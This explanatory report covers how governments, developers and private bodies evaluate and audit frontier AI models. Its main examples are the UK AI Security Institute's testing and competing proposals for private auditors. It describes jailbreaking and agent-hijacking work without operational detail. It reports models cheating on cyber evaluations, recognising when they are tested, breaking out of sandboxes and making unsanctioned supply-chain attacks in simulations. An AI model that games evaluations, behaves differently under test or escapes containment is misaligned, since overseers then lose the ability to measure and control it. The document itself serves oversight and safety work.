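# Government and industry AI evaluations: who tests, who enforces and how staff move between them

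## What AI evaluations are, who runs them and what is in dispute

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can get it to do despite its safeguards. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, run these tests before a release, mainly to look for dangerous abilities such as helping with biological weapons or breaking into computer networks. Since 2023, governments have set up bodies that run similar tests, including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both of which depend on agreements with the companies. Private evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, work at the companies' invitation. Several organisations may therefore test the same model in the weeks before its release, and it is not obvious what each of them adds.

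An audit covers more than an evaluation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit of a frontier developer as one in which a third party with deep access to non-public information rigorously verifies the company's safety and security claims and assesses its systems and practices against relevant standards. An evaluator may test whether a model can write a working attack on a web browser, while an auditor also examines who could steal the model, how the company uses it internally before release, and who decides whether a bad test result delays a launch. The paper argues that model tests alone cannot support a verdict on a company, because a model can pass every test and still be stored on a poorly secured server. A government audit is one that a public body carries out or commissions.

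### From a risk to a report

Developers publish their test results in a document called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a model released on 22 September 2026, is a typical example. The work behind such a card usually happens in much the same order.

An evaluation starts from a risk. Evaluators trace a path from some ability of the model to a harm in the world. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an AI Security Institute guide from before February 2025, calls this stage risk modelling. From that path, evaluators can derive a threshold, a level of ability that ought to trigger some action. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains the two thresholds Anthropic uses for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make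 a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

Evaluators test for CB-2 with tasks that stand in for the harm, because they can't let a model help build a weapon. Question sets take the least effort, and a second AI model marks the answers against an expert's rubric. Agent tasks take more. Evaluators give the model tools and a target, such as a "flag" hidden in a computer system, and check whether it reaches the target. In red teaming, specialists try to get harmful help from the model. Uplift studies, which are slow and hard to design, compare people who have the model with people who have only existing tools such as a search engine. Tasks can also become unreliable, because their answers may be in a model's training data. One remedy is to use material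 newer than that data. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better*, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on software flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after the model's knowledge cutoff of 30 April.

What an evaluator can learn depends on access. Outsiders who use the public interface get the same model as any customer, with its safeguards on. They can test whether the safeguards hold, but this is a poor way to find out what the model can do. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names, Fable (strict safeguards, open to all) and Mythos (looser safeguards, for vetted users). When Fable 5.2 blocks a cybersecurity request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A tester who missed the switch would be scoring Opus 4.8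 instead of Fable 5.2.

To measure what a model can do, evaluators need a version without its safeguards. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra protections it applies in production. For a test simulating a covert influence campaign, it used a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training. The deepest access extends beyond the model to the company's documents and people. Brundage and colleagues list training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff interviews. Outsiders need this access to check whether a company follows its own safety policy.

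A model's first answer is often not its best, so evaluators try to draw out better ones, a step known as elicitation. They reword prompts, change settings, train the model further on similar tasks, or wrap it in software (scaffolding) that lets it use tools and try again. In an August 2026 update on its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI reported running capability tests at maximum reasoning effort to get an upper bound, and safety tests at the lowest settings, which match most everyday use. The true limit of a model's ability may be higher than such tests show. The AI Security Institute (AISI) treats it as an open question how much of that ability any evaluation can bring out, since a motivated attacker may find a technique that the testers missed. Scores can also come out too high if evaluators refine their methods on the same tasks that count for the score, so AISI keeps the two sets of tasks separate.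 A newer difficulty is that models often notice signs that they are being tested. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic found Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of an evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model, and that the company acknowledged this makes their behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict.

Scoring is easy when the task is to find a hidden flag, but it was much less clear-cut in Anthropic's biology exercise for Mythos 5.2. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results from the company's November 2026 card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In one scenario, about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of the 16 participants said that finishing within 16 hours would have been impossible without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work unaided would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no report so far has scored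 above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic noted "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". Anthropic decided that these results did not amount to replacing a rare expert. Mowshowitz agreed, but wanted to know what number would have changed the answer.

The developer then writes the report, which often includes work by outside testers. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 has sections on cyber tests by Irregular (a private evaluator), CAISI and AISI, and another on Apollo Research's tests for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Outside testers usually work under private contracts. Brundage and colleagues point out that the public rarely sees the terms, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the testers' work. The whole process takes from days to months. AISI allowed one to two weeks for automated tests (including checking and reporting),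 another one to two weeks for manual work if those tests raised a concern, and several weeks for full red teaming or uplift studies.

### Four jobs that are easy to confuse

The phrase "testing AI" covers four separate jobs: setting the test, running it, judging the result and compelling a response. Much of the argument about government's role depends on which job the speaker means.

Developers set most of the important tests because they write the thresholds. CB-1 and CB-2 are Anthropic's terms, while OpenAI has a separate scale that runs up to "High" and "Critical". Governments and private evaluators build their own tasks, and the AI Security Institute has argued that governments should also have a significant role in setting thresholds.

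Running tests is the job all three groups share. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported five cyber evaluations of its own alongside AISI's tests on a simulated network. The outside testers for Mythos 5.2 were AISI, METR and a group called Frontier Design.

AI companies judge for themselves whether their models meet a threshold, and they are not always lenient. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra met the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity and its High threshold for AI self-improvement. Anthropic applied a similar threshold to Mythos 5.2, based on whether AI had doubled the pace of the company's AI research. It stated in the model's card that it believed the model had not, and no outsider had the authority to settle the question. Mowshowitz objected, citing METR's estimate from a few days earlier of a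 speed-up of about 1.9 times, possibly as much as 3. METR's figure referred to a later internal model, which weakens the comparison, though he considered the two models close in ability. The day after the release, Anthropic disclosed in the filing for its share sale that it had determined that it met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

Almost no organization that evaluates AI models can force a developer to act on the results. AISI, CAISI and METR can tell a developer what they found, but the developer decides what to do about it. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act, has legal powers. In the United States, the clearest case of compulsion so far came through trade law. According to Bike4Mind's archive page *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, access to those two models stopped on 12 June 2026 after a government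 export-control directive.

### What a second evaluator adds

Whether a government test is worth the money when the developer has already tested the model depends on whether the two evaluators complement or duplicate each other. They are complementary if they find or achieve more together than either does alone.

Some invented figures make the point. Suppose that a developer's tests catch 70% of a model's serious flaws and a government's tests catch 40%. If the two are independent, so that the government is as likely to catch a flaw the developer missed as any other, then both miss 0.3 × 0.6 = 18% of flaws, and together they catch

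1 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 82%.

The government has added 12 points. If it only repeats the developer's tests, it still catches 40% of the flaws, but the developer has already found all of those, so the total stays at 70%. If it instead targets the flaws the developer missed, the same 40% is more than enough to cover the remaining 30%, and the total could in principle reach 100%.

So the value of the government's testing depends on its catch rate among flaws that the developer missed, not on its overall catch rate. That rate is 40% if the two teams' chances of finding a flaw are independent, which is a generous assumption. Flaws that are hard for one team to find are usually hard for the next, particularly when both teams use similar tools and hire from the same places. A second evaluator adds value by working differently from the first.

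OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that in July 2025 a CAISI team with expertise in cybersecurity and AI agents found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The team first thought that OpenAI's protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer systems that the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. This is OpenAI's own account, and without knowing how many flaws all the testers missed, we can't tell what share government testing catches. But the case does show that government testing contributed something, even on a product that had several layers of in-house testing.

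A government may also contribute more than detection. Its evaluators can draw on classified knowledge of what hostile groups are trying to do and where they get stuck. They can run the same test on models from rival companies, which no single developer is well placed to do. A public body with no stake in sales may be easier to believe, although political pressure can damage that credibility. If it is believed, even repeating a company's test is useful, because it can expose misreported results. Finally, a government can pass laws, and a legally enforceable finding may change a release when a request would not.

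### What people disagree about

The broadest dispute is whether public bodies can enforce standards while contracting out the technical work. Supporters argue that the state can demand access and order changes, pay specialists to run the tests, and remain responsible for the outcome. Without that authority, access depends on developers' consent. In September 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Politico reported that the White House had asked both firms to keep new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. The next month, in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, the UK's AI minister confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation, still under voluntary agreements. Sceptics reply that an agency which cannot run a test cannot tell a good contractor from a bad one, that contractors may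 depend on developers for income, and that companies share less with an inspector who can fine them. Brundage and colleagues propose that private auditors do the work under a non-profit overseer, with government approval of its standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation.

The dispute over staff concerns a small pool of people, because good elicitation requires skill in fine-tuning and building agents, as does capabilities research, the work of making models more able. One view is that every engineer who joins a public institute is one fewer available to work on a developer's next model, so public evaluation slows frontier development a little even when it finds nothing. The opposing view is that most recruits would have worked on safety or in universities anyway, that developers can fill the gap by offering salaries few ministries can match, and that a few years of public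 testing may prepare people for jobs in industry. Such moves also raise an older concern about the revolving door, the movement of staff between a regulator and the industry it oversees. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for auditors who move in either direction.

Critics and defenders of government audits also disagree about whether audits can keep pace with new models. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* explains that a set-up error had given the model more access to internal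 systems than AISI intended. The result therefore does not show that the model could have got in from outside. Critics still see the episode as typical. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 within ten weeks, Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and a regulator that needs months may end up approving models that customers have already stopped using. Defenders answer that much of what an audit covers, such as governance and safety culture, changes slowly enough for periodic inspection. They can add that a test still provides useful information when a model beats it. After Zero Energy, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to consider any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier out of date.

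## Proposals for dividing evaluation between governments and private bodies

Most proposals for government evaluation of AI leave some of the four jobs (setting the test, running it, judging the result and compelling a response) to private organisations, but they disagree about which ones. Three of the most detailed proposals range from a mostly public arrangement to a market in which AI companies would buy their regulation from licensed firms.

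### A public office for measuring AI

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) proposed that governments measure AI systematically, as they already do with inflation and road traffic. At the time, governments learned about AI mainly by bringing experts together, which Whittlestone and Clark thought too ad hoc and slow. The paper distinguished measurement, which answers a question about a system (such as whether it works equally well for people with different skin tones), from monitoring, which repeats the measurement so that officials notice change.

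Under this plan, the government decides what each project is for and keeps the core infrastructure (the combined datasets, search tools and indexes). It can subcontract other parts to companies or universities, especially work that needs deeper technical expertise. For example, officials might decide they need to know how fast image generators are improving, then pay researchers to read the papers and score the progress.

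They wanted governments to do the central work in-house for three reasons. The results are more likely to fit policy when the people measuring work closely with policymakers. The work also trains public servants who can then advise other departments and deal with industry on better terms. Finally, a government that owns its tools can apply them to new questions, so it depends less on outsiders. They also recognised that such an office could fail if it were isolated from the departments that make decisions and produced numbers that nobody used. To avoid this, they proposed starting with small pilots, each meeting an existing need in a specific part of government.

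Their best example of public measurement comes from face recognition. In 2018 the Gender Shades project found that products from IBM, Microsoft, Amazon and others performed unevenly across genders and skin types. It built on a dataset and method that NIST, the US standards agency, had developed earlier. In 2019 NIST tested more than a hundred systems and also found significant differences between demographic groups. The public and outside work complemented each other, since NIST's groundwork made the Gender Shades test possible and NIST then covered far more products.

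In a footnote, the 2021 plan narrows the government's role to analysing products on the market with no more access than an ordinary customer has, and expressly does not ask to see companies' internal intellectual property. Customer access is enough to find bias in a face-recognition product, but not to test an unreleased model with its safeguards off. Read strictly, the plan leaves out the pre-release tests that AISI and CAISI now run. It also concedes in another footnote that governments would mostly not check for themselves whether products comply with the EU's AI rules, which were then only a proposal. Governments would define what the check involves, so that industry could not decide how its own products are assessed.

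Whittlestone and Clark ended by predicting three consequences if governments built nothing. Companies would exploit the gap to release technology with harmful side effects that governments had no tools to address. Officials would fall further behind industry in what they knew, face unpleasant surprises, and legislate in a hurry. Private interests would fund measurement schemes designed around narrow commercial needs. Governments did build testing bodies from 2023, so nobody can observe what would have happened without them. Private money has arrived, but its motives are broader than the third prediction suggested. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a non-profit that campaigns for outside audits of AI companies. Its funders include the AI Underwriting Company, which has proposed a standard for insuring AI, but also grant-makers such as Coefficient Giving, according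 to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026).

### Private auditors under a public overseer

AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, is the lead author of the second proposal. Brundage and colleagues accept that government testing is useful, and they credit AISI and CAISI with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before release. But they object to relying mainly on governments. Audits of frontier developers need deep specialist skill, and most governments struggle to hire and keep enough people who have it. Auditors also need lasting access to confidential material and have to adapt quickly as the models change. Governments are often weak in these areas, and Brundage and colleagues think those weaknesses are especially serious in AI auditing. Apart from the question of competence, they argue that having private bodies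 do the auditing prevents any single institution from holding all the power over AI oversight.

They don't trust a purely private system either. They think the failures at Enron and Wirecard show the danger of auditors earning most of their revenue from a few large clients. So they want governments to set minimum requirements for auditors' independence and competence, accredit or supervise audit firms, and punish negligent or misleading audits. The auditors could be for-profit or non-profit.

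Such an audit is worth less the more the auditor has to take on trust, and the paper sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) on this basis. At AAL-1, the auditor spends a few weeks or perhaps months on one system, with access to several versions of the model and the ability to switch off its safety filters, but still takes the company's statements largely at face value. Such an audit can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, but it will miss an undisclosed training run or any deliberate concealment. The paper lists METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples.

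An AAL-2 audit takes months at least. Auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests, read its decision records, interview staff in several departments, and confirm that the model they examine is the one customers get. They can catch sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but not a sustained cover-up. The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

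AAL-3 is closer to permanent supervision. It runs for years, auditors may examine any system or decision, and someone other than the company must fund it. Under AAL-4, auditors assume the company is actively trying to cheat. This level adds short-notice inspections, tamper-evident logs and physical checks of the computing hardware, and is meant for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

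They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year, though they call these figures very uncertain. In January 2026 they considered AAL-4 infeasible, but thought it might be ready by late 2027 if serious investment began soon. They also expect AAL-4 to need government involvement for legitimacy, enforcement and access to national security information. Private auditors would thus do a smaller share of the work as the stakes rise, which is somewhat at odds with the general case for private auditing.

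Under the proposal, a non-profit modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) would oversee the AI auditors. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act created the PCAOB after the Enron scandal to oversee the firms that audit listed companies. The non-profit would set government-approved standards, accredit auditors and inspect their work, and it could fine them. It could inspect an audit by, for example, having a second auditor repeat it with the same access. As a hybrid body, it could pay more than government salaries while keeping public enforcement powers. To make it harder to capture, several governments could appoint and remove board members, many of whom would come from outside both the AI and the auditing industries.

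These powers apply to the auditors, not to the AI developers. The paper relies first on customers, investors, insurers and government purchasing rules to put pressure on developers. It discusses a legal duty to undergo audits without recommending a particular design, and notes that existing laws contain few substantive safety standards to audit against.

The paper recognises that payment is the weak point. An auditor whose fee does not depend on the verdict may still want to be hired again. Accounting rules elsewhere treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies about 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. There are few frontier developers, and even a specialist firm with six clients paying equal fees would get about 17% of its income from each. The paper calls for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways of paying auditors.

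### A market in licensed regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) goes further and proposes handing regulation as well as auditing to private bodies. Clark also co-wrote the 2021 paper, and he and Hadfield first circulated this idea in a 2020 preprint, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*. They see a "technical deficit" in current policy, because governments struggle to turn legal rules into technical requirements. They also see a "democratic deficit" when governments leave that job to industry standards bodies, because people whom voters cannot remove then make political choices. Engineers could safely write the standards for steam boilers in the nineteenth century because everyone agreed that boilers should not explode, but people do not agree on what counts as a fair hiring algorithm.

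In their scheme, the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses several private regulators that can show they achieve them. AI companies must buy the services of one but can choose which and switch between them, so the regulators compete on cost and efficiency. They are not supposed to compete on safety, because every licensee has to meet the same public standard. A private regulator could impose requirements on its clients and collect fines, and the government could suspend or revoke its licence. One regulator could hold licences in many countries, each with its own standards, which would spare AI companies some of the burden of separate national regimes.

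The proposal includes an example about biological weapons. A government announces that by a certain date every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, and it appoints an expert group to decide who gets a licence. The group begins with a general principle, roughly that a licensee's work should justify high confidence that the best available attacks on a model would not help non-state groups produce dangerous toxins. The experts decide what "high confidence" means, assess the first applicants, and keep re-examining the licensees as attacks improve. More specific requirements or numerical measures come later. Several US bills and state laws now adopt some form of licensed or registered private auditor.

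The division of the four jobs looks like this:

| Job | Whittlestone and Clark | Brundage and colleagues | Hadfield and Clark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the test | Government sets objectives and defines what a compliance check involves | Auditors choose methods under standards that government approves | Government sets outcomes; private regulators turn them into technical requirements |
| Running it | Government teams and subcontractors | Private auditors | Licensed private regulators |
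| Judging the result | Government analysts, though usually not for formal compliance with EU rules | The lead auditor judges the company; an overseer judges the auditor | The private regulator judges the company; government judges the regulator |
| Compelling a response | Published rankings, and regulation informed by the measurements | Customers, insurers and public purchasing; possibly a legal duty later | A legal duty to buy regulation; fines by the regulator; loss of licence for a poor one |

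### Is weak government a reason to delegate?

Both 2026 proposals rely on the claim that governments lack the capacity to do this work. The same facts could instead justify a larger government budget, if money and better rules would fix the weakness.

Public bodies struggle to hire expert evaluators mainly because of pay, and the proposed overseer would avoid this by paying more than government salaries. If a body with public powers can pay enough to hire people who inspect auditors, it could in principle pay enough to hire people who test models. The difficulty of hiring experts is therefore more an argument against ordinary civil-service pay scales than against public evaluation. CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent shows that a public body can recruit people skilled enough to be useful, though not yet how many.

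The need for access counts against the conclusion that Brundage and colleagues draw. They acknowledge that evaluators today depend on companies' goodwill. A private auditor has no more right to a company's files than a public one, and only the state can create such a right. Companies may share less with an inspector who can fine them, which is a fair argument for private auditors but has little to do with whether governments are capable of evaluation.

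Pace is harder to call. Governments do move slowly, but an AAL-2 audit also takes months, whoever performs it.

Hadfield and Clark argue that more funding would not be enough. Even if a government hired the best engineers, they say, it would not give them the incentives or support to invent new ways of regulating, because innovation of this kind is "not what the public sector is good at". That seems too strong. NIST's early work on face recognition gave later researchers a dataset and a method, and Hadfield and Clark's own account of China includes another counterexample. After China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, a committee of the national standards body turned them into numerical tests. A model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set that it ought to answer. Hadfield and Clark note that the effect of these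 tests on the quality and cost of the systems is still unknown, and a one-party state can intervene inside companies in ways that Western governments can't. Still, the case suggests that a public body can write detailed technical tests fairly quickly when it has the authority and the will.

The strongest argument for private auditing is about concentrated power, because it would apply even if the public agency were highly capable and well funded. A government that trains, buys, tests and approves AI models may not be a neutral judge of them, and separate private auditors offer some protection against that. This argument supports private auditing alongside a strong public body rather than in place of a weak one.

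### Judging the private auditors

Delegation does not remove the need for public expertise. Hadfield and Clark say outright that governments would have to develop the technical skill to evaluate private regulators. What delegation can do is reduce the number of people involved. Suppose ten developers each undergo one audit a year, and each audit occupies 12 specialists for six months. The audits take

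10 × 12 × 0.5 = 60 person-years.

A public overseer that repeats two of the ten audits needs 12 person-years of its own, a fifth of what it would need to do every audit itself. But its specialists must be about as skilled as the people whose work they check. The two groups together also use 72 person-years instead of 60, which is a real drawback in a field this short of people.

Private regulators are meant to compete only on cost and efficiency, which works as long as the government can hold quality constant. If the government can't tell good work from bad, competition makes things worse, because the easiest way for regulators to win clients is to ask less of them. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes this argument against licensing schemes in which developers select and pay their own verifiers. It proposes compulsory liability insurance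 instead, so that an insurer loses its own money if it assesses risk badly. This improves the incentive, but only for harms that an insurer can price and afford to cover. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work best for the everyday risks of using AI, and less well for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

Outcome-based licensing is also hard to apply to rare disasters. A government can compare regulators by counting the crashes of the self-driving cars they oversee, but it can't wait for a few biological attacks to learn which regulators' clients were responsible. In the red-teaming example, the "outcome" is an expert group's confidence in a testing method. Judging a testing method is itself technical evaluation, so the licensing office would need the skill that government was supposed to lack.

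Governments would also find it hard to revoke a private regulator's licence. The threat is credible only if companies can move to another regulator, and Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that this requires enough business to support several. A handful of frontier developers might support only two or three regulators, so closing one could leave a monopoly. Licences in several countries would not bring regulators much more business if their clients were the same few firms. Even *Both eyes open* (2023), which models such a market formally, assumes that one government is strong enough to make AI companies use a regulator.

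The later proposals therefore seem to depend on the in-house work in the 2021 plan more than they compete with it. A government that has run some evaluations itself, even if not most of them, will have staff who can see what is missing from an auditor's report. Supporters of private regulation partly agree. In *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman accept that private governance cannot do some things that governments can. Freedman works for Fathom, a non-profit that promotes licensed verifiers.

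### The authors' own interests

Many of the people behind these proposals have a stake in the result. Clark co-founded Anthropic, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?*, and Hadfield listed an affiliation with OpenAI in an earlier version of their article, *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Brundage advised OpenAI until October 2024, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. AVERI does not perform audits, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, but some of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that do this kind of testing or could take it on, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company fund AVERI and have staff among the co-authors. Fortune reports that AVERI has also taken donations from current and former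 employees of frontier AI companies, though not from executives.

These ties are a reason to examine the proposals closely, but they don't show which way an author will lean. While at Anthropic, Clark co-wrote both the most government-led of the three plans and the most market-based. Industry interests also differ. Auditing firms gain from compulsory audits, while developers would like to choose their own inspector and have good reason to fear one with access to everything. Excluding everyone with industry ties would also remove many of the people who have run serious evaluations. The paper with the longest author list also states that being named on it does not imply agreement with every claim.

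The ties matter most where readers have to rely on the authors' judgement for a factual claim. One such claim is that a private audit can be both thorough and affordable, which real contracts will test. Another is that governments cannot attract and keep enough skilled evaluators. The public institutes' hiring records are better evidence on that than the authors' affiliations.

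## The UK AI Security Institute: government testing without legal powers

The UK government has been able to hire skilled evaluators. Its AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In May 2024 it reported a technical team of a little over 30 researchers. However, the institute has no legal power over the companies whose models it tests.

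### Status, money and access

AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The trade association techUK (2024) explained that AISI was not a regulator and meant its evaluations as early warnings rather than certificates of safety. This is still the case. The UK has no single law on AI, and AISI's findings are not binding, as Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* points out.

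A New York Times article from spring 2026, which The Indian Express ran as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, reported that AISI had £360 million (about $480 million) in government backing and roughly 100 staff. The article doesn't give the period the money covers, so the figure can't be treated as an annual budget. Even so, AISI is larger and better funded than its US counterpart.

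Developers give AISI access to their models before release under voluntary agreements. Google DeepMind widened its agreement in December 2025 to cover more joint research, and Microsoft agreed in May 2026 to work with AISI on dangerous capabilities and safeguards. AISI gets far more access than a customer does. It can switch off a developer's cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking requests, and it has attacked the internal monitors that frontier developers run. In Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, describes testing a range of models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps". AISI doesn't claim to test every release.

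AISI shares its test results with the developer and makes a selection public. It also works with Britain's national security agencies. In late 2024, AISI and its US counterpart published joint pre-release reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. According to its website, AISI reported cyber results in 2026 for several named models, including Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3. Some results still become public without the model's name. For example, a New York Times reporter watched AISI's red team extract a recipe for anthrax from a chatbot, and the newspaper agreed not to identify the chatbot.

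### What AISI builds and what it pays others to do

AISI writes its most sensitive tests itself. By November 2024 its staff had spent thousands of hours on test suites for cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous agents, safeguards and effects on society, according to the institute's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*. AISI also wrote Inspect, the software it uses to run evaluations, and released it free for others to use.

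Most of the outside work that AISI advertises is grant-funded research. In October 2024 it invited bids of up to £200,000 for work on how society can withstand AI risks, and the following April it announced 20 winners, for a total of at most £4 million. The Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems do what their designers intend, announced its first 60 projects in February 2026. It had £27 million to spend, some of it from partners. Together the two schemes come to at most £31 million, less than a tenth of the £360 million.

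On a smaller scale, AISI has also offered a bounty for new evaluations, funded the research group Epoch AI to interview AI researchers, and worked with Irregular to study the cost of cyber tests. This division of work is close to what Whittlestone and Clark proposed in 2021, with the core infrastructure inside government and specialist questions handled outside it. But AISI gets much deeper access to models than they asked for.

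### Findings that the developers did not already have

AISI's safeguard testing is the clearest evidence that it adds something. Its red team looks for universal jailbreaks, methods that get a model to answer almost any forbidden question. AISI has bypassed the safeguards of every system it has tested. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, AISI's testers found universal jailbreaks within minutes in earlier models but needed several hours in later generations. In spring 2026 the team took about six hours to get hacking advice out of the newest version of ChatGPT.

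Xander Davies, who leads the team, told the New York Times that companies try to fix what AISI finds and report back. He did not describe a particular fix. Developers have their own reasons to strengthen safeguards, so AISI can't take credit for all of the improvement. The time an attack takes also depends on the attackers' skill. If AISI's team became more skilled over the same period, the safeguards improved more than the rise from minutes to hours suggests.

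In February 2026 AISI published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A new attack method is more useful than a single flaw because a developer can run it against every later model. In September AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker corrupts software that the target already trusts. OpenAI owns all the models and could have made the same comparison, but it would have needed a test that looked for this behaviour.

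In other cases AISI mostly confirmed what a company had already announced. In April 2026 Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public because it feared that the model could find and exploit flaws in networks around the world. AISI, the only government body outside the US with access, published its results six days later, which showed a marked improvement in multi-step attacks. Anthropic already knew this, but nobody else had much reason to take its word, because a company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also advertising it.

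None of these cases gives AISI's catch rate among the flaws that developers missed. Developers and AISI could estimate it if each wrote down its findings before they compared notes. Suppose a developer finds 20 serious flaws and AISI finds 12, of which 8 appear on both lists. AISI has found 8 of the developer's 20, or 40%. If the two searches are independent, AISI has also found about 40% of all the flaws, which makes the total

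12 ÷ 0.4 = 30.

The developer missed 10 of the estimated 30. AISI caught 4 of those 10, and neither found the other 6. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. The estimate of 30 is probably too low, because real searches are seldom fully independent, which makes the two lists overlap more. It would still be better evidence than a collection of successes.

### Simulated networks

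AISI tests AI agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, such as Zero Energy, where an agent works alone towards a goal over many steps. In early 2026 AISI ran seven models on two purpose-built ranges. That spring, GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish.

Such tests can show a jump that shorter tasks hide. Suppose that an attack has ten steps, the agent gets one try at each, and it succeeds at any step 90% of the time. It completes the whole attack with probability

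0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%.

If a model's success rate at each step of a ten-step attack rises from 90% to 97%, its success rate for the whole attack more than doubles, from about 35% (0.9¹⁰) to about 74% (0.97¹⁰). AISI saw something like this with Mythos Preview, which continued the existing trend on separate hacking puzzles but improved significantly on the multi-step simulations.

The scores depend heavily on how AISI sets up the test. With Irregular, it found that evaluators must let recent models work for a long time, at considerable cost, to see what they can do. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy range in all 12 attempts, but an error had given it extra access. The small number of attempts is a minor problem, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row only about one time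 in 20. The error matters far more, because repeating the test would not correct it.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) compared rival companies' models and found in 2026 that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two leading models that anyone can download and run ("open-weight" models), matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Measuring this gap helps a government judge how long it has before a dangerous ability spreads beyond any company's control, but the results go out of date quickly. In December 2025 AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. By May 2026 AISI had found that the doubling had sped up.

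### The charge of duplication

Critics of the institute warned in 2023 that it would slow innovation or repeat work technology companies were already doing, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*. The usual reply is that companies can't be left to mark their own homework, as Rishi Sunak, who founded the institute as prime minister, told the New York Times. The institute argued in 2024 that state evaluators can also bring national security expertise to a test. That may be the best reason for government testing, but outsiders can hardly check it because much of the evidence would be secret.

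Raconteur reports that OpenAI and Anthropic objected to the lack of standardisation between British and American tests. A company working with both governments' testers has to explain its system twice and then respond to two sets of results that may not be comparable. The two governments have partly addressed this by testing together, most recently on Kimi K3 in July 2026.

Complete standardisation would make the duplication worse, though. It makes more sense to standardise how evaluators report results and contain models during tests, while letting each keep its own tasks and methods of attack.

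### The incident of July 2026

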